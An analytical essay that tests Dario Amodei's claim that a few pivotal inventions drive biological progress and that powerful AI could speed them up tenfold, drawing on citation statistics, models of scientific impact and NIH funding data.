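# Do a few pivotal inventions drive scientific progress, and could AI produce them faster?

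## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

A pivotal invention is a technique, tool or idea that makes a large amount of later research or treatment possible. Standard examples from biology are DNA sequencing, which reads an organism's DNA, and CRISPR, which edits it. If a small number of such inventions accounts for much of the progress in a field, then anything that produced them more often would speed up the whole field.

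Dario Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist and now heads the AI company Anthropic, estimates in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. He guesses that powerful AI could raise that rate at least tenfold, so that biology and medicine would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". By the end of those 5 to 10 years, he expects that medicine will have eliminated most cancer, will prevent Alzheimer's disease and nearly all natural infectious disease, and may have doubled the human lifespan to about 150 years.

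A month later he put the argument in terms of money, in an interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said the United States spends about $2 trillion a year on Medicare and other health insurance, while he estimated that about $1 billion a year pays for the discoveries that changed medicine. He put the number of such discoveries in the history of biology at "mid double digits", or perhaps the low hundreds. Then he asked whether a million AI systems working together could find a thousand.

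Most of the $2 trillion pays for patient care, which nobody expects to produce discoveries. Research spending is the fairer comparison. Amodei gave a round figure of $100 billion for the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States. One billion dollars is 1 percent of that, compared with 0.05 percent of the $2 trillion. He offered all of these numbers off the cuff.

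### The inventions on Amodei's list

Some basic cell biology explains why Amodei chose his examples. Nearly every human cell carries DNA, a long molecule that stores information in the order of four chemical "letters". One copy of the human genome contains about 3 billion pairs of these letters. A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a protein, the type of molecule that carries out most of a cell's functions. To make a protein, the cell copies the gene into a short-lived molecule called messenger RNA, or mRNA, then uses the copy to assemble the protein. Cancer begins when cell division goes wrong. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that biology's biggest problem is that researchers can see little of all this and change even less.

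Some of his examples help researchers see small structures. Light microscopes first showed that cells exist, and modern ones use fluorescent labels that make a chosen structure glow. Electron microscopes use beams of electrons instead of light and show far smaller details. An atomic force microscope records the shape of a surface by running a very fine tip over it. DNA sequencing determines the order of the letters in a piece of DNA, and DNA synthesis builds a molecule with an order the researcher has chosen. The cost of both has fallen by several orders of magnitude in about two decades.

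The other techniques intervene:

- CRISPR edits genes in living cells. A short piece of RNA guides a cutting enzyme to a matching place in the DNA, and researchers use the cell's own repair of the cut to disable or rewrite a gene. Other gene-editing tools came earlier, but CRISPR is much more exact, cheaper and easier to use, as UCSF Magazine explains. Newer versions change the chemistry of the DNA and leave its sequence alone, according to the bioengineer Stanley Qi in Stanford University's *What is CRISPR?* (2024).
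- Optogenetics controls neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain. Researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, and a flash of light then makes those neurons fire.
- An mRNA vaccine carries the mRNA for a piece of a virus. The patient's cells make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To aim the vaccine at another virus, designers change the mRNA sequence.
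- CAR-T therapy turns a patient's own immune cells against a cancer. Doctors take out T cells, add a gene for a receptor that recognises a marker on the cancer cells, and return them to the body. Amodei counts some types of leukaemia as largely cured by it.

Amodei also includes two ideas, the germ theory of disease and the link between the immune system and cancer, but most of his list is tools. A footnote in *Machines of Loving Grace* cites the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner, who ranked new techniques ahead of new discoveries and new ideas as sources of scientific progress. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) adds two older cases. Restriction enzymes, which bacteria use to cut up the DNA of viruses, let scientists splice genes from one organism into another, which launched the biotechnology industry. Much of modern diagnostics relies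 on PCR, a method of copying DNA that uses a heat-resistant enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring.

The entries differ greatly in scope. CRISPR gene editing is one technique, whereas "microscopy" covers several centuries of separate instruments, so the count depends heavily on how they are grouped. Amodei's own figures vary accordingly. He writes of about one major discovery a year and, a few lines later, of "a few discoveries per decade" that enabled most of biological understanding. At one a year, the "mid double digits" from the interview would cover only about the past fifty years.

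### What "powerful AI" means

The tenfold figure applies to what Amodei calls powerful AI, which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such an AI is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and programming. It can do whatever a person can do from a computer, such as ordering materials, directing experiments and using the internet. It can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots. Millions of copies can work at once, separately or together, and each takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

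The AI Amodei has in mind would be a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has people or robots carry them out, and invents new ways to measure things. This is his reply to the many biologists who doubt that AI can do much for their subject, because better analysis cannot make up for poor data. In the interview he pictured a professor with a thousand AI graduate students, and AI systems later leading the laboratories.

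He then asks how much such a workforce would help, using the economic concept of marginal returns. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots add little. He defines the marginal returns to intelligence as how much faster a task goes when whoever does it becomes smarter and everything else stays the same. These returns are low where something else is the bottleneck, and his candidates include the speed of living cells, missing data and the law. He rejects the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days, since hardware and experiments take time. He also rejects the view that the outside world already limits the pace of change so much that more intelligence would hardly matter, although he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he has in some ways more sympathy for this view. As an example of someone who holds it, he named the economist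 Tyler Cowen, whom he understood to expect radical change to take 50 or 100 years.

### The four premises

Taken apart, the argument has four premises:

1. Progress is concentrated. A small number of pivotal inventions drives more than half of progress in biology.
2. Talent limits the rate of pivotal inventions. With many more gifted researchers, biology would produce them at least ten times as often.
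3. Researchers can pursue most of them in parallel. Serial dependence, in which one discovery has to come before anyone can attempt another, affects only a minority.
4. The rest of biology and medicine follows from them. Once the inventions exist, ordinary research and new treatments keep up.

A simple calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the first and last premises. Let *f* be the share of progress that comes from pivotal inventions, and suppose these inventions arrive ten times as fast while everything else continues at its old pace. Overall progress then speeds up by a factor of 10*f* + (1 − *f*). If *f* is one half, the factor is 5.5, and 50 to 100 years of progress take about 9 to 18 years. If *f* is one tenth, the factor is 1.9. A full tenfold gain therefore requires the remaining work to speed up too, which the fourth premise assumes.

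Amodei defends that premise mainly against the objection that clinical trials are slow. In his view they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so that researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. A treatment with a large effect goes through faster, and he points out that regulators approved the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines in nine months. He allows about a year from start to finish for a drug of this kind, and adds that doctors and patients generally do use new medicines once they exist. Drug-company executives and medical experts are unconvinced. They argue that AI cannot bypass lengthy drug development, trials and approvals, as Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*

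He offers less evidence for the third premise. He believes that "many, perhaps most" of the discoveries are independent of one another, and that hundreds could be made by scientists who were better at connecting existing biological knowledge. He cites his own experience as a biologist, CRISPR, and the success of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the folded shape of a protein. He concedes that AlphaFold is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

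Some of Amodei's own examples also depend on earlier advances. Targeting a gene with CRISPR or designing an mRNA vaccine requires knowing a sequence first. In the interview, he described the history of biology as a succession in which microscopes led to X-ray images of DNA, then to sequencing, and later to gene editing. Much parallel work could still happen at each stage, but whether "most" is right is an open question.

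### Why talent would be the limit

The second premise matters most because it connects intelligence to the rate of discovery. Amodei bases it on three observations.

A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once. If discovery were mostly a matter of running long experiments until one worked, successes should be spread among more people, so he takes the repetition as a sign of skill. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a scientist with one famous result also attracts more money and better students for the next project, and those could produce a second success without unusual talent.

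He also thinks that many of the discoveries "could have been made" years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but by his count they took another 25 years to see that it could be a general gene editor. Lack of support delayed other work, including the research behind the mRNA vaccines. These delays support his premise only if better thinking would have shortened them. Even cleverer researchers would have had to wait if they needed some other tool or result first. Where funders and colleagues were indifferent, they might have ignored a larger supply of good ideas too, unless AI improved the judgement of the people who choose among them.

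The last observation is that successful projects were often "scrappy", or afterthoughts that looked unpromising, and seldom had massive funding. Amodei concludes that ingenuity matters more than concentrated resources, and the $1 billion in the interview reflects the same reasoning. Small budgets alone are weak evidence for this. Cheap projects greatly outnumber expensive ones, so they would produce many of the successes even if each had a poor chance. A small grant also pays for animals, reagents and months in a laboratory, and a cleverer researcher might need just as much of each.

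### Why tenfold and not a hundredfold

Amodei predicts a speedup of at least tenfold, but not a hundredfold, because experiments take time and some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. A century of progress in one year would require too many things to go right at the first attempt, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes and laboratories. Some facts can only be learned by trying things out, and each attempt involves a delay that intelligence does not remove.

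Suppose an invention needs four successive rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months. It will take at least two years, however much thinking goes into it, but a thousand such projects could still run at the same time. Amodei sees delays like this as limiting how soon results can arrive, and much less how many can arrive together. This is why he can be very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year and still be open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, even though the average speed in the second case would be at least as high.

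The same reasoning explains the gap between his two numbers. From a baseline of one discovery a year, a tenfold increase sustained for ten years gives 100 discoveries. The thousand he suggested in the interview would take a hundredfold increase over the same period, so it matches his most optimistic scenario, not his central guess.

### Guesses and later restatements

Amodei has a stake in the answer, because Anthropic sells AI. He acknowledged in 2024 that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits. He describes his predictions as guesses and says he did not use a rigorous method to make his list of expected cures. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he might be "spectacularly wrong about the whole thing".

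Amodei has returned to the idea repeatedly in 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in about 2027. He wrote that powerful AI might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He presented this country of geniuses as a warning, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Amodei thought it might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

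In August, when Anthropic was weeks from an expected stock market listing, Amodei conceded on X that AI companies, including his own, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). On 23 September, after Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a new enzyme system, he again said that most diseases could be cured in five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). He said this was possible if AI came into use at every stage of biomedical research and development, according to the Chinese news service 界面新闻 (2026, *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”*).

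Amodei made the boldest version of the claim in November 2026, in a video for prospective investors in Anthropic's shares (TechSpot, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, 2026). He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in Reece, *Disease relics*, 2026).

EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out two differences from Amodei's 2024 essay. In the essay, the five to ten years began only when powerful AI arrived, and each disease had its own goal. Amodei thought cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95 percent or more, with some rare types persisting. He expected Alzheimer's to be preventable, but warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. He listed heart disease under "improved treatment" and thought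 most mental illness could probably be cured.

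## How unevenly is scientific impact spread?

Amodei's first premise, that a small number of inventions drives more than half of progress in biology, is a claim about how progress is distributed. Nobody can measure progress directly, so researchers have used rough proxies, such as the citations a paper receives, the value of a patent or the number of papers a scientist writes. These all have heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few very large values make up much of the total. The top 1 percent accounts for between about a tenth and about two thirds of the total, depending on the measure.

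### Citations per paper

*Article's Scientific Prestige* (Chen, Koch and colleagues, 2022) analysed 33 million articles from 1990 to 2015 in the Web of Science, a database of academic journals. The median article had 7 citations, but the mean was 22.8 because a minority of articles had very high counts. More than a fifth had no citations. The most-cited article, with 58,002, describes BLAST, a program that searches databases for similar DNA or protein sequences. BLAST is a tool, like most entries on Amodei's list.

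Citation rates differ between fields. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) found in *Universality of citation distributions* that an article with 100 citations is about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. To correct for such differences, they divided each article's citation count by the average for its field and year. The adjusted counts had nearly the same distribution, close to lognormal, across the 14 fields they examined, including biology, microbiology and mathematics.

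In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of those logarithms is the log-spread, written σ, and it alone determines how unevenly the total is divided. The best single fit for all 14 fields was σ² = 1.3, or σ ≈ 1.14. A paper one σ above the median on the log scale has about three times the median number of citations.

The share of the top 1 percent follows from σ in three steps:

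1. On a bell curve, the top 1 percent begins 2.33 standard deviations above the centre. For log citations, that is 2.33σ above the centre.
2. Now count citations instead of papers, so that a paper with 50 citations counts 50 times. The curve keeps its width, but its centre moves up by σ².
3. The cut-off is now only 2.33 − σ standard deviations above the centre. The share of citations beyond it is Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations.

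For the top 10 percent, 1.28 replaces 2.33. By the same reasoning, the most cited papers that receive half of all citations make up a fraction 1 − Φ(σ) of all papers.

| Log-spread σ | Share held by the top 1% | Share held by the top 10% | Papers that hold half the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 12% | 44% | top 13% |
| 1.8 | 30% | 70% | top 3.6% |
| 2 | 37% | 76% | top 2.3% |
| 2.33 | 50% | 85% | top 1% |

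Within one field and year, the top 1 percent of papers therefore receive far less than half of all citations. This result does not depend on one data set. Golosovsky (2020), in *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation*, collected estimates of σ from several earlier studies, and nearly all were between 1 and 1.2. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, found that many fields have similar citation distributions but quite a few do not, so 1.14 is a typical value that doesn't hold in every field.

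Broader collections of papers give higher figures. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found that, on average, the top 1 percent of a world-leading scientist's articles held 30 percent of that scientist's citations and the top 10 percent held 71 percent. A lognormal with σ = 1.8 gives almost exactly these shares. In *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of 1,046 papers from a Brazilian conference on artificial intelligence, the top 1 percent held 27 percent of citations, although that is only about ten papers. *StatCite* (2026) reports that the top 20 percent of statistics articles hold about 80 percent of citations, which would correspond to a σ of about 1.7. These figures are probably higher partly because the collections mix papers of different ages. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, which widens the spread even if the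 papers are equally good.

The lognormal also fails for the most cited papers. Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, followed 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s until 2008. A lognormal curve fitted the 99.7 percent of papers with fewer than 400 citations, but predicted too few papers above that level. A power law, which falls off more slowly, did better up to about 1,000 citations, but it too predicted fewer than the 190 papers found beyond that point. Those 190 papers, about 0.05 percent of the total, had at least 190,000 of the roughly 10 million citations, or about 2 percent.

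Most papers stop collecting citations after 15 to 20 years, but these "runaways" continue. *Fractional stochastic model of citation dynamics with memory and volatility* (2025) likewise finds that the spread of log citations grows roughly as a paper's age to the power 0.13, so a tenfold increase in age widens the spread by about a third. The common practice of counting citations five or ten years after publication therefore understates how far the most-cited papers eventually pull ahead. This matters for pivotal inventions because their uses may take decades to appear.

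Measures of concentration can also change for reasons unrelated to breakthroughs. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, counted citations in the first two years after publication. In 1990, 24 percent of medical papers accounted for 80 percent of the citations. By 2005 it took 33 percent. *The Memory of Science* (2016) traces a similar fall in inequality to the bottom of the distribution, as reference lists grew longer and fewer papers went uncited. The medical figures therefore don't necessarily mean that medicine was becoming less dependent on a few papers.

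### Patents and output per scientist

Citations are a poor guide to what an invention is worth outside science. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000), the economists F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compared the returns on inventions in eight data sets from companies and universities. The top 10 percent of inventions captured between 48 and 93 percent of the returns, depending on the data set. If the returns were lognormal, σ would lie between about 1.2 and 2.8, and the top 1 percent would hold between 14 and 67 percent, a range that includes "more than half" in its upper part. But returns measure what an invention's owner earns, and a pivotal research tool may earn its inventor little while making much other work possible.

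Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy tried to measure that wider influence in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021) by comparing the wording of US patents going back to 1840. A patent scores highly if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that it introduced something other inventors took up. The method works even for periods before patents listed citations. Kelly and colleagues call the top 10 percent by this score "breakthrough" patents. They chose that cut-off themselves, so their work can show when and in which industries important patents appeared, but not what share of progress came from them.

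Scientists also differ in how much they publish. Lotka's law says that the number of authors with *n* papers is proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with a single paper, about 25 have two and one has ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, about 60 percent of authors write just one, the most productive 7.5 percent write half of all papers, and the top 1 percent write about 19 percent. The exponent varies somewhat by discipline, according to an essay on scientific elites at Nintil, a blog on science and how to fund it.

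The same essay reports a larger count by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues. Of some 15 million scientists who published anything between 1996 and 2011, only 1 percent published every year. At least one of them was an author on about 40 percent of all papers and 87 percent of papers with more than 1,000 citations. Most papers have several authors, so these figures overstate how much the group did by itself. Frahm and Shepelyansky found that, at individual universities, a tenth of the scientists received about 65 percent of the citations.

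### How this compares with "more than half of progress"

Amodei suggests that perhaps one discovery a year accounts for more than half of progress in biology, which is a much stronger claim than one about the top 1 percent. Chen and colleagues classify about half of the articles in their data as medicine or biology, or roughly 640,000 a year. If each major discovery were a single paper, one paper in 640,000 would have to account for half the total, which would require a σ of about 4.7. It is fairer to treat a discovery as a cluster of papers. If the cluster contains 1,000, the required σ drops to about 3, which is still far above anything in the citation data and slightly above the most concentrated of Scherer and Harhoff's data sets.

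The first premise could still be true, because a paper's contribution to progress need not be proportional to its citations. A paper with 1,000 citations may have contributed far more than 100 times as much as a paper with 10. If contribution grows as the square of citations, and citations are lognormal, σ doubles from 1.14 to 2.28 and the top 1 percent of papers account for 48 percent of the total contribution, up from 12 percent if contribution is proportional to citations. For σ to reach 3, contribution would have to grow as citations to the power 2.6. Nobody has established the right power, so the premise depends on a judgement about how much more a great discovery is worth than an ordinary one, which citation counts can only partly inform.

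### Skill or luck?

Even if progress is as concentrated as Amodei thinks, the reason matters. If the biggest successes go to the most able scientists, greater ability should produce more such successes, but if they are mostly luck, the number of attempts matters more.

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the Physical Review journals for at least 20 years. They measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years and found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for the first paper he published. John Fenn, who won the chemistry prize in 2002, did the work after Yale had forced him to retire.

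This "random-impact rule" is compatible with the observation that scientists do their best work when fairly young. They publish many of their papers in those years, so the best one is likely to be among them. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the order of each scientist's papers but kept the number per year the same, the timing of the best paper looked just as it did in the real careers. The rule also held for scientists in six other disciplines, including biology.

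They then tested two models. In the first, every paper's impact is a random draw from one distribution that all scientists share, so that scientists differ only in how many papers they write. This model failed. Scientists whose other papers did well also had better best papers, which should not happen if success is pure chance. In the second model, the impact of a paper is

impact = *Q* × *p*

where *p* is a fresh random draw for each paper and *Q* is a factor that belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career. *Q* reflects a scientist's whole record, so one famous paper barely changes it. It also picked out Nobel laureates better than total citations or the number of papers did.

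Taking logarithms turns the product of *p* and *Q* into a sum, so their variances add. The variance is 0.93 for *p* and 0.21 for *Q*, which means chance accounts for about 82 percent of the variation between papers and *Q* for 18 percent. Chance here includes everything that changes from one paper to the next, including the choice of problem and the collaborators, so some of it may be skill that varies between papers.

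*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the same model to 1.2 million scientists, along with film-makers, musicians and authors, and found a larger role for skill than the earlier study had. The share due to chance was 52 percent in theoretical computer science and 56 percent in astronomy, with other sciences in a similar range. One likely reason for the difference is that the physicists in the earlier study had all lasted 20 years in the field, so they probably differed less from one another than scientists in general do.

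The model's stable *Q* supports one of Amodei's premises, that the same people make major discoveries more than once. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026), in *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, found similar persistence in Ireland, where researchers with more than one paper in the top tenth of their field in one year tended to have more in later years.

According to the model, ten times as many researchers with the same mix of *Q* would write ten times as many papers at or above the level of impact that one paper in a thousand now reaches. Raising every existing researcher's *Q* by a factor of about 2.3 would have the same effect. A physicist at the 96th percentile of the sample has about 2.3 times the *Q* of a typical one. A moderate increase in *Q* makes such a large difference because the number of papers falls quickly at high levels of impact, so shifting the whole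 distribution carries many more papers past the threshold. The advantage of raising *Q* over adding researchers is even larger for rarer successes.

According to Sinatra and colleagues, a scientist with a *Q* of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers for the best of them to reach 30 citations on average. A scientist with a *Q* of 10 and the same output can expect a paper with 250. Doubling their output adds 7 citations to the first scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's. Sinatra and colleagues conclude that low-*Q* scientists can hardly improve their chances by writing more, but both scientists' best papers gain about the same proportion of citations, between a fifth and a quarter.

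This arithmetic supports Amodei's second premise less than it first seems to. It suggests that better researchers would produce many more hits, but the model describes differences between scientists at a given time and provides no direct evidence about what happens when all of them improve. Citations are partly a competition for attention, so if every scientist's *Q* doubled, their papers could not all receive twice as many citations unless reference lists or the number of papers grew to match.

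The second is that nobody knows what *Q* consists of. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge this and mention education, institution and the size of the research community as possible influences. If a high *Q* reflects a well-funded laboratory and well-connected colleagues, an AI system could be much more intelligent than any physicist and still not have a high *Q*.

Other researchers dispute the model itself. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that the results might be explained by scientists copying citations from other papers' reference lists. Statistical studies of repeated misprints suggest that about 80 percent of citations are copied this way. The original copying model contradicts the physicists' data, but an improved version could fit them. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) accepts that *Q* explains the differences between scientists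 but finds that it does not capture how one scientist's impact changes over time, including stretches of unusually good work.

### Credit and contribution

The more basic objection is that citations record who gets the credit. A pivotal paper may depend on hundreds of minor ones that supplied measurements, ruled out dead ends or made a method reliable. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of astonishingly mediocre men, a view sociologists call the Ortega hypothesis. The opposing view, that leading scientists build mainly on other leading scientists, is called the Newton hypothesis, after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

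The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested Ortega's view in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). As Nintil describes the study, they took the most-cited paper of each of 84 physicists and looked up whose work it cited. About 60 percent of the references went to scientists at the top nine departments, who made up 21 percent of physicists, and 70 percent went to winners of at least one award, who made up 26 percent. Even papers of minor importance relied disproportionately on eminent scientists. The Coles tentatively concluded that physics could train far fewer people without slowing down.

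The figures are less dramatic than the conclusion, because a fifth of physicists is a broad elite and 40 percent of the references went to people outside it. In reply to a similar objection, the Coles argued that such contributors are easy to replace. A theorist like Murray Gell-Mann would be hard to replace, they said, but many physicists could have written a paper that Gell-Mann cited once.

A much larger study, *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010), supported the Coles' conclusion. It sorted nearly 870,000 papers from 2003, and the work they cited, by how many citations each had received. In every field, papers in the top 1 percent cited other top papers more than lesser papers did. This contradicts Ortega's view, which implies that the best papers should cite middling work as often as middling papers do. The pattern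 was strongest in the life and health sciences, the fields that matter most for Amodei's claim. To check whether researchers were simply citing work that was already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which had had no time to become famous, and the results hardly changed.

Even so, all of these tests use citations to decide what a paper depended on, and citations leave things out. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts object, as the essay at Nintil explains, that if a paper draws together ten earlier ones, later authors may cite only that paper and not the ten. Some authors also seem to cite documents without looking at them. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, found evidence of this in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis itself, where errors about the Coles' work passed from one article to another.

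Citation counts may also understate the importance of pivotal tools, because scientists stop citing a method's source once the method is standard. Nintil points out that the original work on PCR would have far more citations if every paper that mentions PCR cited it.

Fame seems to explain only a little of the concentration. In a study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, summarised by Nintil, papers from the year before a scientist won a prestigious research appointment gained about three extra citations, and papers from two or more years before gained none. The effect shrank over the next ten years. The Coles had similarly found that physicists who would win a Nobel Prize within a few years averaged 62 citations in 1961, against 42 for those who already had one.

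Citations and expert judgement can still identify different researchers as outstanding. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin compared highly cited researchers in the Irish data with winners of peer-reviewed grants and found that the two groups differed substantially. The typical grant winner had either no paper in the top tenth or fewer than the typical highly cited researcher. Either method could be missing important work.

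*Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (Rodríguez Navarro and Brito, 2018) argues that there is no separate class of great papers, and that "all papers count, although some count more than others", because one lognormal curve covers both the top 1 percent of papers and the other 99 percent. A smooth distribution does show that no natural line separates great papers from ordinary ones. But it doesn't show that all papers count, because the distribution could look the same whether or not the great papers depended on the ordinary ones.

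Determining whether contributions to science are as concentrated as the credit for them requires knowing what would happen without the minor work. Bornmann and colleagues found that a notable share of the references in top papers went to middling work, but they acknowledge that their data cannot show whether the top papers could have been written without it.

The nearest thing to an experiment is the hiring of physicists in the United States, which rose and then fell between 1963 and 1975. According to Nintil, Stephen Cole and Meyer found in 1985 that the proportion of newly hired assistant professors whose work was later cited stayed about the same throughout, so the number of such scientists rose and fell with hiring. Cole withdrew the earlier suggestion that physics could shrink without loss. The result still leaves much open, since attracting some citations is a low standard. Of those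 hired between 1963 and 1965, 45 percent received no citations over 11 years in the periods Cole and Meyer checked.

A more direct test would be for historians to take one pivotal invention at a time, list everything it needed, including data, materials and failed attempts that never appear in a reference list, and estimate how soon someone else would have supplied each item. If others could easily have supplied the minor inputs but not the final step, the contribution was about as concentrated as the credit. If several groups were about to take the final step anyway, the winner received more citations than that person's contribution warranted. And if the minor inputs were slow to produce and hard to replace, a supply of brilliant researchers would speed up pivotal inventions only if the ordinary work those inventions depend on sped up too.

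## How small a share of research money pays for breakthroughs?

Amodei estimates that a small fraction of research spending, about $1 billion a year, pays for the discoveries that changed medicine. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he asked whether AI could turn this fraction "into a much larger fraction and raise its quality". His comparison suggests that most research money achieves little and that a better judge of research could get far more out of the same budget, though he did not propose cutting the other spending.

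### The real figures

Americans spent $5,278.6 billion on health care in 2024, according to official data reported by the American Medical Association. Amodei's figure of $2 trillion could still be right, because it covered only Medicare and other health insurance. His figure of $100 billion for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is more than twice the agency's 2024 budget of $47.4 billion, as reported in Times Higher Education's *'Alternative history' shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* (2025).

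| Total | Amount | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance, Amodei's figure | $2 trillion | 0.05% |
| All US health spending, 2024 | $5.28 trillion | 0.02% |
| NIH, Amodei's figure | $100 billion | 1% |
| NIH, actual budget, 2024 | $47.4 billion | 2.1% |

The argument hardly changes if the share is 2 percent instead of 1. The $1 billion figure matters more, because it is a guess and depends on which costs are included.

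The direct cost of a pivotal invention can be tiny. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes the case of gene targeting, a way to change a chosen gene in a mammal's cells. In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, gene targeting, had almost no chance of working. The NIH awarded the grant and advised Capecchi to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, and within four years he had strong evidence that it worked. Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize in 2007 for the techniques behind "knockout" mice, which researchers have used to learn what thousands of genes do.

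The average NIH project grant in 2007 paid $225,000 a year in direct costs, so four years of work at that rate would cost $900,000. Knockout mice cost more than that in total, since Capecchi shared the Nobel Prize with two other scientists who had their own laboratories. CRISPR gene editing probably cost more, but not vastly more. Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for it, was an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity. An NIH evaluation puts such an award at about $600,000 a year in direct costs, plus salary and equipment, or $3 million in direct costs over five years. Some landmark projects are expensive, such as the Human Genome Project at about $3 billion, but $1 billion looks far too high for an invention like gene targeting.

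### Counting failures and foundations

The direct cost excludes failed projects. If one project in 100 like Capecchi's succeeds, each success costs $90 million. At one in 1,000, each costs $900 million, close to Amodei's figure for a year in which biology makes one major discovery. At one in 50,000, each costs almost the entire NIH budget. Nobody knows the true rate, so the same invention could account for a negligible share of research spending or most of it.

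The direct cost also leaves out earlier research. Gleevec, a drug that transformed the treatment of one type of leukaemia, blocks a protein called BCR-ABL. Its developer, Brian Druker, told Fierce Biotech (*'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may*) that the work would have been impossible without earlier NIH-funded research. He listed methods of staining chromosomes, the discovery of cancer-causing genes, gene mapping, gene cloning and the discovery of kinases, the enzyme family that includes BCR-ABL. Much of that work also served other purposes, and there is no accounting rule for how much of its cost to assign to Gleevec.

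The number of new drugs linked to NIH funding depends on what counts as a contribution. Of the 356 that US regulators approved from 2010 to 2019, *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs approved* found NIH-funded patents for only 34. *Ginexi Written Testimony* (2026), submitted to the US House of Representatives, puts the number at 354 when any contribution from NIH-supported work counts. The patent count misses unpatented research, while the broader count includes research that a drug may hardly have needed.

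### Could reviewers have picked the winners?

Even a very small productive share would be useful to a funder who could recognise it in advance. The NIH already tries to do this by having panels of scientists score each application. The agency converts the score into a percentile, where 0 is the best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested these scores in 2015 on more than 130,000 project grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants from the same field and year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact papers and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents. Reviewers therefore added information not found in the applicant's CV.

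Reviewers also had some success at identifying the most important work. Grants with scores near 0, the best, each produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1 percent by citations than grants near the 10th percentile. That is a large difference, because the average grant produced only about 0.05 such papers, or one for every 20 grants. Still, most of the best-scoring grants produced none.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH seldom funds grants with worse scores and some of its institutes stop funding near 10. Among these grants, the score explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. Grants in the top two percentiles did better than the rest, but scores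 from 3 to 20 barely distinguished one grant from another. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 percent produced no citations.

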